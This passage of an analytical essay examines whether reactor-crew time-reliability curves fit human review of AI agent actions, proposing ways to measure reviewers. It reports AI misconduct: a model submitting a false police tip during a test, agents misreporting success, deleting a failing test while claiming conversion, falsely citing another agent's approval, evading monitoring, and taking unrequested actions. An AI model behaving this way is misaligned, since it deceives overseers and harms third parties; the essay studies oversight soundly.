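A wrong rejection can do little harm if the agent has another way to do the work. When Anthropic's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach, so a wrong rejection typically leads to one retry. Cancelling an urgent repair to the database could do far more harm. An analyst can include these losses by adding a term for the share of harmless changes rejected multiplied by the loss from each rejection. More review time may also reduce that share, in which case the original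 formula undervalues a longer window.

It may not always be clear which rejections were wrong. Turan had three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label the same 125 actions. Their agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were AI models and the actions were chosen to be difficult, so human reviewers might agree more often on ordinary changes. The company would still have to decide what counts as harmful before it could estimate either kind of error.

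## Where calibration on reactor crews stops applying

Every estimate so far of how often harmful changes get past the database reviewer has started from a curve drawn for reactor crews, who work in a narrow setting. In 1993, Dougherty described these crews as having plenty of support staff and fairly clear goals, following detailed emergency procedures, and learning of events almost entirely through instruments and alarms. He left out everyday life, where conditions are more varied and people's responses are harder to predict.

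Reviewing an agent's changes differs from the work of reactor crews in at least eight ways. The table gives the likely effect of each difference on a failure probability taken from a curve calibrated on those crews.

| What held for the crews | What holds in AI review | Effect on the borrowed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm starts the clock | A harmful action may look like any other | Far too low |
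| A crew follows tested procedures | One reviewer works alone, perhaps with a checklist | Too low |
| The plant keeps producing new symptoms | The held change stays the same | Too low for long windows |
| Crews in training expect a fault | Nearly every change is harmless | Too low |
| Diagnosis takes minutes | Some decisions take seconds | Wrong in either direction |
| Readings come from instruments | The agent describes its own work | Too low |
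| The plant changes little over the years | The model changes every few months | Wrong in either direction |
| Crews work until the plant is under control | Reviewers stop when they choose | Far too low |

### When nothing sounds the alarm

A time-reliability curve starts when people could first know that something is wrong. The database reviewer at least gets a notification, even if it looks the same for every change, but some harmful actions give nobody any signal.

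On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

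Neither Anthropic nor the police had an obvious cue that something was wrong. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms, so a search for violations of those instructions might have missed the tip. To the police, a false tip looks much like a true one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to police.

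If an analyst had started Swain's clock when the model submitted the form, the curve would have put the chance that nobody had diagnosed the problem after a day at 1 in 100,000. In the timeline used for the database, the 72 days are part of the notification delay, which the analyst subtracts from the window before reading a curve. The window was already negative because the model could not take the form back, and no curve applies to a negative window, however well calibrated it is.

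A rate can't be estimated from one incident, and the harm here was small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip in one of four categories of unintended behaviour and describes the cases identified to date as having had minimal real-world impact. That description can only cover the cases somebody found. A company that estimates its reviewers' speed from known incidents has the same problem, because its records don't yet include the slowest detections.

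Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This response did not depend on people noticing sooner. The equivalent for the database would be to remove the agent's ability to make changes whose harm nobody would see.

Timing can also start too late. In Dougherty's example, a reactor is losing coolant, and operators know that they will have to draw water from a sump once the fresh-water tank runs dry. They expect the alarm for the switch, so a curve that starts at the alarm underestimates how likely they are to respond in time. A database reviewer who has followed a long migration and knows that its last step deletes the old tables has also had time to prepare. Such reviewers are probably a minority when agents submit dozens of changes a day.

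### One reviewer and a fixed text

Reactor curves describe whole crews, and one person working alone is slower than the fastest of four. If working alone raises the median time from 4 minutes to about 7.3, as in the Oak Ridge example, the chance of not finishing within 10 minutes rises from 6.3% to about 30%. This correction assumes that the four people work independently, which is not quite true of a crew sharing a control room.

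Crews also have better instructions than most reviewers. After Three Mile Island, American plants had to write new emergency procedures based on symptoms, which give the crew something definite to check. Dougherty explains that the procedures for boiling-water reactors rely on instrument readings such as the water level in the reactor vessel, while those for pressurised-water reactors rely on the loss of a safety function such as cooling. A database checklist can give reviewers something definite to check for some harms, such as a missing backup. It is harder to write a symptom for "this change gives the wrong people access to customer records", because the checklist's writer would have to foresee which people and which records.

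For long windows, the most important difference is that a plant keeps changing. If a crew misreads a leak, another reading will change a few minutes later and give them a second chance to identify it, as probably happened with the late crews at Halden.

The tail of a reactor curve overstates how much extra time helps a reviewer, because the text of a held change is the same at 30 minutes as at 3. Reviewers can produce symptoms of a problem themselves by running the change on a copy of the database, and a company that lets them do so has more reason to use the tail. Once a change goes live, symptoms also appear unprompted as complaints and failed queries, but by then they are evidence of damage.

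### Rare faults among routine approvals

Reactor crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. The database reviewer sees 55 changes a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, so they meet a harmful change about every 18 days and get used to approving changes in between.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

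Even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of changes if one in 1,000 is harmful, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The evidence of carelessness comes from the planted commands in the same study, where 86.4% of paid testers approved something clearly dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more alert than ordinary users. Anthropic published all these figures to justify replacing most prompts with its own automatic check, and it chose what to compare. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the database change is one of those.

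The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a piece of work, 13 times the rate for single prompts. Some of this reflects taste, since a person may simply have wanted something else. Users may also reject more plans because a plan comes once, while they still have a view about what should happen. Anthropic had earlier used the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying close attention to what they approve when prompts are frequent.

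No crew in the reactor studies approved a thousand harmless alarms before a real one. The closest parallel is the 1984 HCR model's penalty for operators with too little to do, which EPRI later dropped. That penalty lengthened the median response time by only 28%, far too small a correction for reviewers who approve most of the dangerous commands they see.

### Decisions in seconds

The curves' data run from a few minutes to perhaps half an hour, but people decide many permission requests in seconds. An analyst who wants figures for such short times may be tempted by the reaction-time laws of experimental psychology. The best known is the Hick–Hyman law, from experiments of the early 1950s in which people pressed a key that matched a light:

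reaction time = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals, a is the time to see the signal and move the finger, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the choices. With round values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 for b, a choice between two keys takes about 0.44 seconds and a choice among eight takes 0.68. By this formula, a reviewer with 2 seconds to approve or cancel a change has more than enough time.

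The law applies only when the person already knows which signal goes with which key. The database reviewer has to work out what the change does before there is a signal to match, and the law has no term for that step. The law describes part of the execution time, and using it for diagnosis would make a 2-second review look almost certain to succeed.

Swain's curve errs in the opposite direction for some tasks, underestimating reliability because it assumes that people always fail in the first minute. Dougherty objects that, right after a reactor shutdown, operators can reliably verify that a safety system has started, even with very little time. They know what to look for and where. The same is true of a database reviewer who has practised cancelling table deletions on sight. But software that can recognise a table deletion could also block it without a reviewer, so the company gains little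 from the reviewer's speed.

### Plausible summaries and changing models

AI agents describe their own work, and reviewers with little time may rely on those descriptions. Reactor instruments can fail, as the stuck readings at Halden did, but they do not produce written explanations of why nothing is wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the AI oversight lab Transluce, found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. A similar share included a severe case of evading monitoring.

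In one session, the agent had to update a set of software tests. It removed one that kept failing and mentioned the removal in its private reasoning, but reported the tests as converted. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a separate review agent had approved their work. A database reviewer who believes the change has already passed another check has less reason to read it closely.

The 2% is a share of sessions. The share of harmful changes that come with a misleading summary could be far higher, because an agent that has failed at something has more to cover up than one that has succeeded. Misleading summaries mainly raise the miss floor, because a reviewer can believe one and approve the change with most of the review window left.

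The agent also changes. Swain's curve, drawn in 1983 for crews reading dials, was still roughly right between 10 and 20 minutes for Korean crews at digital displays, because the reactors and the people had not changed much. AI products change faster than research on them. Anthropic published its comparison of automatic checks in August 2026, but had tested the versions available on 17 July. It noted in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version of its check, which could change the results. Anthropic also strengthened its own check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases in a two-week pilot. The check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

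A new model or a new filter alters the mix of changes that reaches the reviewer. The effect on the median time is hard to predict, because the remaining harmful changes may be subtler, which would lengthen it, or the agent may explain its changes better, which would shorten it. At twenty harmful changes a year, the company would see only about five in the three months before the next model arrived, too few for it to notice that its old curve no longer fits.

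### Time available and time used

The most important difference is that the curves' horizontal axis shows the time available to a crew, on the assumption that the crew will use it. This is usually reasonable in an accident, because a crew that stops too early still has a damaged plant to deal with. A reviewer, however, is finished with a change once they approve it. The hold limits how long they can spend, and they decide how much of that time to use.

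Let T be the time window and U the time the reviewer chooses to spend. The analyst should read the curve at whichever is shorter:

P(no diagnosis) = 1 − F(min(T, U))

where F(t) is the chance that the reviewer would have understood the change after t minutes of reading. The table applies this to the usual median of 4 minutes and sigma of 0.6.

| Time the reviewer spends | 10-minute window | 30-minute window |
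|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 88% | 88% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| As long as the window allows | 6.3% | 0.04% |

If a reviewer spends 2 minutes on every change, the company would pay for the extra 20 minutes and get no benefit.

A time-reliability curve can make careless review look excellent. In a simulator, observers usually stop the clock when the crew takes the right action. In a review queue, the software stops it when the reviewer clicks, right or wrong. Suppose a company fits a lognormal curve to its review times, and its reviewers approve almost everything after about a minute, with a sigma of 0.6. The formula then puts the chance of running out of a 10-minute window at about 6 in 100,000. For reviewers who read carefully for 4 minutes, with the same sigma, it would be 6.3%, so a lower predicted failure rate may mean that reviewers are reading less.

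Permission prompts are the extreme case because the agent normally waits until the user answers. The time available has no limit, so any of the reactor curves would put the chance of failure near zero. Yet some testers approved dangerous commands even though they had not run out of time.

Crews also sometimes choose how to use their time. Dougherty recounts that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio held off on a step their emergency procedure required, because they doubted it was the best course and were already working on another plan. The plan worked, but only after the point at which they should have taken the step. The regulator judged their choice unsafe and kept the plant shut for 14 months, and the utility later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. A time-reliability curve would have been too pessimistic here, because they would have counted as failing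 to respond even though they understood the situation. Unlike a careless reviewer, they were still paying attention to the event while they waited.

### An experiment that imposed time pressure

If reviewers choose how long to spend, a deadline affects how many reviews time out and can also change how people work within the time they have. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a set of rules, and the best medicine accounted for the most symptoms. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a passable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

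In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, randomly assigned to have timers on the screen or not. One timer counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. When it reached zero, it turned red and began counting into negative numbers, but people could still answer. Some participants had no AI help, some saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after answering themselves, and others got a random mix.

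"Overreliance" below means the share of flawed recommendations, wrong or merely passable, that people accepted. Accuracy gives half credit for a passable medicine.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| AI advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| AI advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

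People who saw the advice first worked nearly twice as fast under the timers and lost almost no accuracy on average, partly because they agreed with the AI, which was usually right. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 59% of the time, compared with 41% for people without timers. A reviewer of AI actions is there to catch those errors. If these rates carried over to the database, about twelve of the twenty harmful changes would go live under time pressure and about eight without it.

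The 60 seconds were only a recommendation, so no answer in this experiment came too late to count. A time-reliability curve that counted only late answers as failures would therefore have given both groups a failure probability of zero. In the NRC's framework, the timers raised Pc but did not change Pt.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off between five-minute shifts. Overreliance did not rise significantly when the timers were on, apparently because people who had worked a timed shift kept up the pace when the timers were off. This suggests that reviewers may keep working fast after a rushed week ends. It also means that comparing the same reviewers before and after a change to the hold could hide its effect.

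People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second. A crew usually includes both more and less trusting people, but a lone reviewer on the night shift may be one of the more trusting ones every night. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the trusting group scored 70% when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. This suggests that the database software could help such reviewers by hiding the agent's summary until they have written down what the change does.

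The puzzles put all the information on one screen, the participants were online volunteers paid a few dollars, and choosing the wrong medicine harmed no one. Time pressure also affects reviewers in different ways, and the order in which they see things matters. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that giving people less time to revise a first answer usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they kept that answer. Rastogi and colleagues found that more time made people less likely to anchor on the AI's answer.

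Work from 2026 suggests that removing time pressure is not enough to make reviewers catch errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants had no fixed deadline for spotting defects and still missed 55% of them. Anthropic's testers had even less reason to hurry over a single command. Swaroop and colleagues studied an AI that was right 60% of the time on puzzles. People have more reason to agree with a modern agent that is right far more often.

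### The case for keeping the shape

Even if all of this is true, one could still argue that the general shape of the curves carries over. A person cannot catch what they have not had time to read, so the failure probability must start near 1 and fall as time passes. Some reviews will take much longer than the typical one, so the curve will have a long tail. The puzzle experiment fits the claim that failure becomes less likely with time. Without AI help, people who averaged 86 seconds scored 0.66, while those who averaged 44 seconds scored 0.51.

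The curve's shape can also lead to a sensible decision when the numbers are wrong. Suppose the company sets its hold using the crew-based median of 4 minutes, but its lone reviewer's median is really 7.3 minutes. With the costs used earlier, it would choose a 10.1-minute window when the best one is about 15 minutes. Its total cost would be about $49 a change, compared with $41 for the best window and $100 for no review.

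The argument fails when the reviewer does not use the window. If the same company's reviewer had the 4-minute median but stopped reading after 2 minutes, the fixed 10.1-minute hold would cost $20 and leave $88 of expected harm, for a total of $108, which is more than the cost of no review. A wrong median costs the company a few dollars, but a curve based on the length of the window instead of the time spent reading can make the whole hold a waste.

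Dougherty called time-reliability curves "refreshingly simple" but thought they took almost no account of context, and that people misused them because they were easy and seemed objective. He said he did not intend to do away with the older methods. He mainly objected that analysts read off a probability without analysing the task. That objection is stronger when the curves were never drawn for the task in question.

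For AI review, the curve's shape is better evidence for comparisons than for absolute probabilities. If a permission change takes reviewers four times as long to understand as a table deletion, it needs a longer hold, whatever the exact probabilities. The shape is much weaker evidence for a statement such as "our reviewers miss 6% of harmful changes", because that figure depends on every row of the table at the start of this section.

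### When to use a borrowed curve

Because most of the errors make failure look less likely than it is, a borrowed curve is safer for rejecting an arrangement than for approving one. A company may use one as a rough screen if four conditions hold:

1. Something marks the action as suspect when it arrives, and harmless actions rarely set off the same mark.
2. The window is between about two and five times the reviewers' median time. Dougherty suggests two as a possible minimum, since performance at the median is no better than a coin toss, and finds the estimates unbelievably low once the ratio passes three to five.
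3. The median comes from reviews that reached the right answer, by people working under the same conditions as the real reviewers.
4. Reviewers who have not finished are still reading when the window closes, and do not approve the change early to clear the queue.

If the estimate is still too high for the company to accept, the company should lengthen the hold, block by default or take the decision away from the reviewer. The main exception is a reviewer who has drilled a simple rule. The curve may be too harsh for that reviewer, and a short trial would be fairer.

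A company should not use a borrowed curve for harms that give no cue, for permission prompts that people answer all day, or for windows of a few seconds. It also should not use one for undo periods of hours or days, where missed notices and misreadings matter more than slow diagnosis. Choosing a different curve would not help in any of these cases. The company should not quote a borrowed probability to an auditor or a customer as the rate at which its own reviewers fail. It should repeat the screen whenever the model, the filter or the review display changes.

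For the database, a 10-minute window is 2.5 times the assumed median, so it is inside the range. The borrowed curves give a 6% to 10% chance of running out of time, provided the company adds a warning that singles out risky changes and its reviewers use the time. With two reviews ahead in the queue, the window is 2 minutes, which is half the median, and it fails the screen, so no probability is needed. Passing the screen at 10 minutes means only that the hold is worth testing on the people who will review the changes.

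## Measuring a curve for the actual reviewers

The company can replace the borrowed curve by planting known harmful changes among its reviewers' normal work, giving each review a random deadline, and counting how many of the planted changes the reviewers catch at each deadline.

Nuclear researchers are also trying to replace estimates with measurements. *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024) explains that analysts usually rely on interviews to estimate how long a task takes, which makes it hard to justify a figure or show how much times vary. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) compares estimates from the Halden study with recorded times. One team of analysts thought that crews might wait up to 11 minutes after a tube rupture before shutting down the reactor,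 and might then run out of time. In the simple scenario, crews shut it down after 2 minutes 23 seconds on average.

### Why review logs are not enough

The company's software already records how long each review takes, but nobody knows how many harmful changes the reviewers missed. Even if somebody did, comparing quick reviews with slow ones could wrongly suggest that more time makes reviewers less reliable, because hard changes take longer to review and reviewers also miss more of them. The figures below are invented.

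| Harmful change | Missed in reviews under 5 minutes | Missed in reviews over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Hard to spot | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Longer reviews catch more of both the easy and the hard changes, but they look worse in the bottom row because most of them were of hard changes. If the company gave both types short and long reviews equally often, and the percentages for each type stayed the same, the overall miss rates would be 35% for short reviews and 22.5% for long ones.

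Sorting changes by difficulty would not fully solve this. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people adjust their oversight to the stakes they perceive, the time they have and their confidence in the AI. A long review may mean that the reviewer was already suspicious, which the log does not record.

Applying a proposed deadline to old review times does not work either, because people behave differently when they know about a deadline. In an experiment in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without a deadline, they took longer than 1.4 seconds on 39% of trials. With a 1.4-second deadline and a heavy penalty for missing it, they were late on only about 0.1%, but their accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. An analyst using only the untimed trials would have expected the deadline to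 cause many late answers rather than more errors.

Evidence from assigned time is more useful. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), they then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. Promotion may also change other parts of an examiner's work, so the company should assign its reviewers' deadlines at random.

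### A protocol for the database

1. Collect many different harmful changes, including some based on past incidents, and have the agent submit them with its usual kind of summary. Make sure that the software cannot run them, whatever the reviewer decides.
2. Mix them into normal shifts over several months, at a rate of about 1 in 50.
3. When a reviewer opens any change, planted or real, show a deadline chosen at random from 1, 3, 10 and 30 minutes.
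4. Record the decision, the time taken and the reviewer's reason, as well as the reviewer's identity, the length of the queue and the version of the agent.
5. Count a cancellation as a catch only if the reason identifies the planted harm. Count how many harmless changes the reviewers cancel too.
6. Give a second review to every real change that had a 1- or 3-minute deadline or ran out of time, before it can go live.

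The last step adds a lot of work, since more than half of real changes would need a second review. Without it, the experiment itself would let harmful changes through.

The choice of planted changes can matter as much as the deadline. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Among those who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport and 21% approved an unrequested public post. A company that planted only one of these would get a misleading miss rate.

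Some planted changes should look harmless on their own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but the agent had built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier. A database equivalent would be a routine export from a table after the agent had copied customer records into it.

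Recording the conditions makes the data easier to reuse. Massaiu writes that earlier attempts to build human error databases failed partly because analysts could not tell whether results from one plant applied at another. He also recommends scoring crews by how much time they had left, because most crews succeed and counting failures would not show the differences between those that do. A reviewer who catches a harmful change with 6 of 10 minutes left would score 0.6. If that score fell from month to month, the company would have a warning before misses became common.

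### How often to plant a harmful change

Planting harmful changes at a realistic rate gives too small a sample. About 1 in 1,000 of the agent's real changes is harmful, and planting at that rate would give only 20 cases a year. Planting at 1 in 50 would give 400, but the company's reviewers would see harmful changes about twenty times as often as they otherwise would.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people less willing to report a target but does not consistently affect their ability to tell targets from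 other items. Most of the studies used target rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, so there is little evidence about rates as low as the database's. In experiments such as Yan's and Hossain's, a third or a half of the actions are harmful, which probably makes the miss rates lower than they would be in ordinary work.

*Counting the Bandages* models a reviewer who knows the error rate and checks for as long as checking is worthwhile. In this model, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so a twentyfold increase adds κ × ln 20 minutes, where κ is the average time needed to find a fault. If κ is 5 minutes, that is about 15 extra minutes. Real reviewers may adjust much less, but a miss rate measured with faults planted at 1 in 50 is probably too low. The company could plant faults at 1 in 50 for some reviewers and 1 in 200 for others to see how much difference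 the rate makes.

Planted cases can also improve the performance they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters and mixed in extra trials that always contained one. In one experiment, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 69% to 74%. The gain was mainly for the letter used most often in the extra trials. If the company stopped planting harmful changes after the measurement, it might lose this benefit, and its reviewers' real miss rate would be higher than the measured one.

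Airports already plant threats as a permanent practice, using software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require this and use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats, but that some of the images look unrealistic. Database reviewers could similarly learn to recognise planted changes by their style. Planting changes also does not replace a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into a simulated screening task did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

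Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. The effects probably differ because feedback on planted targets reminds people that targets exist, while feedback on every trial mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of real changes rarely learn whether they were right, so the company should withhold results during the measurement and discuss the misses afterwards.

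The test also needs to last long enough for habits to form. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A one-day exercise would measure reviewers at their most attentive.

### Visible deadlines and their side effects

Psychologists often have people answer when a signal comes at an unpredictable time, instead of showing them a deadline. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of these methods, explains that people then approach every trial the same way, so accuracy depends on how much information they have gathered. But when the delay is long, they may hold back an answer they already have. Database reviewers will see a timer in their real work, so the company should show one in the test.

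When deadlines are mixed, the short ones can make people hurry through everything. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, people took 548 milliseconds on average to answer in untimed blocks when the session also included timed ones, compared with 602 in fully untimed sessions. The company should therefore finish with a few weeks in which every review has the deadline the company plans to use. If the miss rate differs from the one in the mixed test, the company should use the later figure.

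The analysis must compare reviews by the deadline the software assigned. Comparing them by the time reviewers spent would reintroduce the problem with the logs, because reviewers still choose when to stop.

### Fitting two curves to an invented data set

Suppose over a year the company plants 400 harmful changes, 100 at each deadline. The first four columns of the table contain the invented results, and the last three show the number of catches predicted by three fitted curves, one per column.

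| Deadline | Caught | Wrongly approved | Undecided | Lognormal with a floor | Speed-accuracy curve | Lognormal without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 4 | 91 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 minutes | 27 | 11 | 62 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 58 | 24 | 18 | 58 | 59 | 51 |
| 30 minutes | 70 | 28 | 2 | 69 | 70 | 75 |

Statisticians call the undecided reviews censored, because the analyst knows only that they would have taken longer than the deadline. Leaving them out would be a serious mistake, because extra time would then seem to make no difference. Among finished reviews, reviewers caught 71% of harmful changes at 3, 10 and 30 minutes alike. The simple ranking formula used for the Korean crews' times cannot include unfinished reviews.

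For the lognormal curve with a miss floor, the analyst first estimates response time from all reviews, right or wrong. If F(D) is the probability of finishing by deadline D, each finished review contributes F(D) to the likelihood and each undecided one contributes 1 − F(D). The analyst then chooses the median and sigma that make the observed results most likely. (An analysis that also used the exact finishing times would be more precise.) For these data, the median is 4.0 minutes and sigma is 1.0. The miss floor is the share of finished reviews that ended in approval, which is 67 out of 227, or 30%. The probability of catching a harmful change by time t is

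P(caught by t) = (1 − 0.295) × Φ[ln(t/4.0) / 1.0]

The speed-accuracy curve uses only the catches and counts everything else as a miss. The best fit has an onset of 0.6 minutes, a rate of 0.195 per minute and a ceiling of 0.70:

P(caught by t) = 0.70 × (1 − exp[−0.195 × (t − 0.6)])

The two curves agree closely, so the choice between them hardly matters here. The median is the same as in the borrowed figures, but reviewers vary more and the floor is higher. The failure probability at 10 minutes is 42%, compared with 25% from the HCR/ORE curve with the assumed floor of 0.2. With the costs used earlier, the best window moves only from 9.5 to 9.6 minutes, but the total cost rises from $45 to $62 a change. The company would learn that its hold was about the right length and that review was worth much less than it had thought.

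The first method assumes that reviewers are equally likely to be wrong whatever the deadline. With a 1-minute deadline, they wrongly approved 4 of the 9 changes they finished (44%), compared with 29% at the longer deadlines. They may have been rushing, but nine reviews are too few to tell.

Response times also may not be lognormal. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) tested 13 distributions on the times that students and professional operators took for individual steps on simplified reactor simulators. On one simulator, the lognormal was an acceptable fit for operating controls during a tube rupture, but not for looking for information, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The company should plot its own times before relying on a formula.

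Neither fitted curve proves there is a floor. A lognormal curve without one, with a median of 9.6 minutes and a sigma of 1.65, fits the catches less well but narrowly avoids rejection at the usual 5% level. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty telling whether some patients are cured or have just not relapsed yet. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* explains that a study cannot observe cured patients directly, because they look the same as those who will relapse later. A long, flat stretch at the end of the curve suggests some are cured, and *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* develops a formal test of whether a study has run long enough to support that conclusion.

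For a two-hour hold, the curves with a floor predict that reviewers would still miss about 30% of harmful changes, while the curve without one predicts 6%. The recorded decisions also support a floor, because in 28 of the 30 misses at the longest deadline, reviewers approved the harmful change rather than finishing late.

### How many planted changes are enough

If reviewers catch every planted change, the number of cases limits how low a miss rate the company can claim. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the company needs at least ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) cases without a miss, which is the exact form of the 3/q rule for audits. A single miss raises the number of cases needed by more than half.

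| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss | Time needed with no misses, at 400 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 4 weeks |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 9 months |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 7.5 years |

All the cases must have the same deadline. This company can't reach the last row, because its agent will have changed many times in seven years. Large nuclear data sets are also limited by their size. Massaiu mentions simulator studies from the late 1980s with no significant deviations in 1,600 opportunities, which would support a claim of a deviation rate of about 0.2%, but no lower.

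Comparing deadlines also takes more cases than one might expect. In the invented data, reviewers caught 58% of harmful changes at 10 minutes and 70% at 30, but with 100 cases each, the difference could be due to chance. The company would need about 250 cases at each deadline for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved 32.5% of harmful requests with a chronological log of the agent's steps and 24.2% with a redesigned display, but with 120 harmful requests in each group, the adjusted difference was also compatible with no effect.

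These sample sizes assume independent cases, but one reviewer's misses are correlated. The usual correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of cases per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between cases seen by the same reviewer. If eight reviewers share 300 planted changes and ρ is 0.05, the 300 cases are worth about 106. With no misses, they would support a claim of about 2.8% instead of 1%. For the invented data, the same correction widens the 95% interval for the miss floor from 24–35% to 20–39%. Reusing the same few harmful changes causes a similar loss, and Hossain and colleagues allowed for both in their analysis. Adding reviewers and writing new harmful changes can therefore help more than collecting extra cases from the same people.

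### Starting from a nuclear curve

Bayesian updating lets the company use a nuclear curve until it has enough data of its own. The analyst treats the curve as a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and decides how many reviews it is worth. For the chance of running out of time, a simple version is

updated estimate = (w × prior estimate + late reviews) / (w + all reviews)

where w is the weight given to the prior, in reviews. The table starts from the HCR/ORE estimate of 6.3% at 10 minutes, while the reviewers' true rate is 18%.

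| Planted changes reviewed | Late reviews | Estimate with w = 100 | Estimate with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 16.9% | 17.9% |

With a heavy prior, the estimate is still a third too low after 100 reviews. A prior this wrong does even more harm at long deadlines, where failures are rare. HCR/ORE gives a 0.04% chance of running out of time at 30 minutes. If the company collects 20 reviews with none late and sets w, the prior's weight, to 100, the updated estimate is 0.03%. That figure comes almost entirely from data on reactor crews, though it could be mistaken for a measurement of the company's own reviewers. The 20 reviews alone can rule out only rates above about 14%.

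Kim and colleagues updated Swain's curve in a similar way, using a lognormal prior and a binomial model for the crews' failures. When none of the n crews failed, they used the failure probability that would give a 50% chance of that result, which is 1 − 0.5^(1/n). For nine crews this is 7.4%. That is a reasonable central estimate, but an auditor who wants 95% confidence would need to use 28%. Kim and colleagues say they need more data before their curve can give accurate values.

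A company that uses a nuclear prior should give it little weight, and should publish the results from both a light and a heavy weighting. If the two results lead to different decisions, the company needs more reviews. The prior should cover only late reviews, because HCR/ORE does not estimate the miss floor.

### What an auditor should ask for

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* gives people who check nuclear analyses a basis for their questions, but leaves them to judge which practices matter for a particular decision. It also warns that a company can't use cautious assumptions as an excuse for not analysing a problem. I found no equivalent guide for AI review, but the following requests would expose most of the errors described so far.

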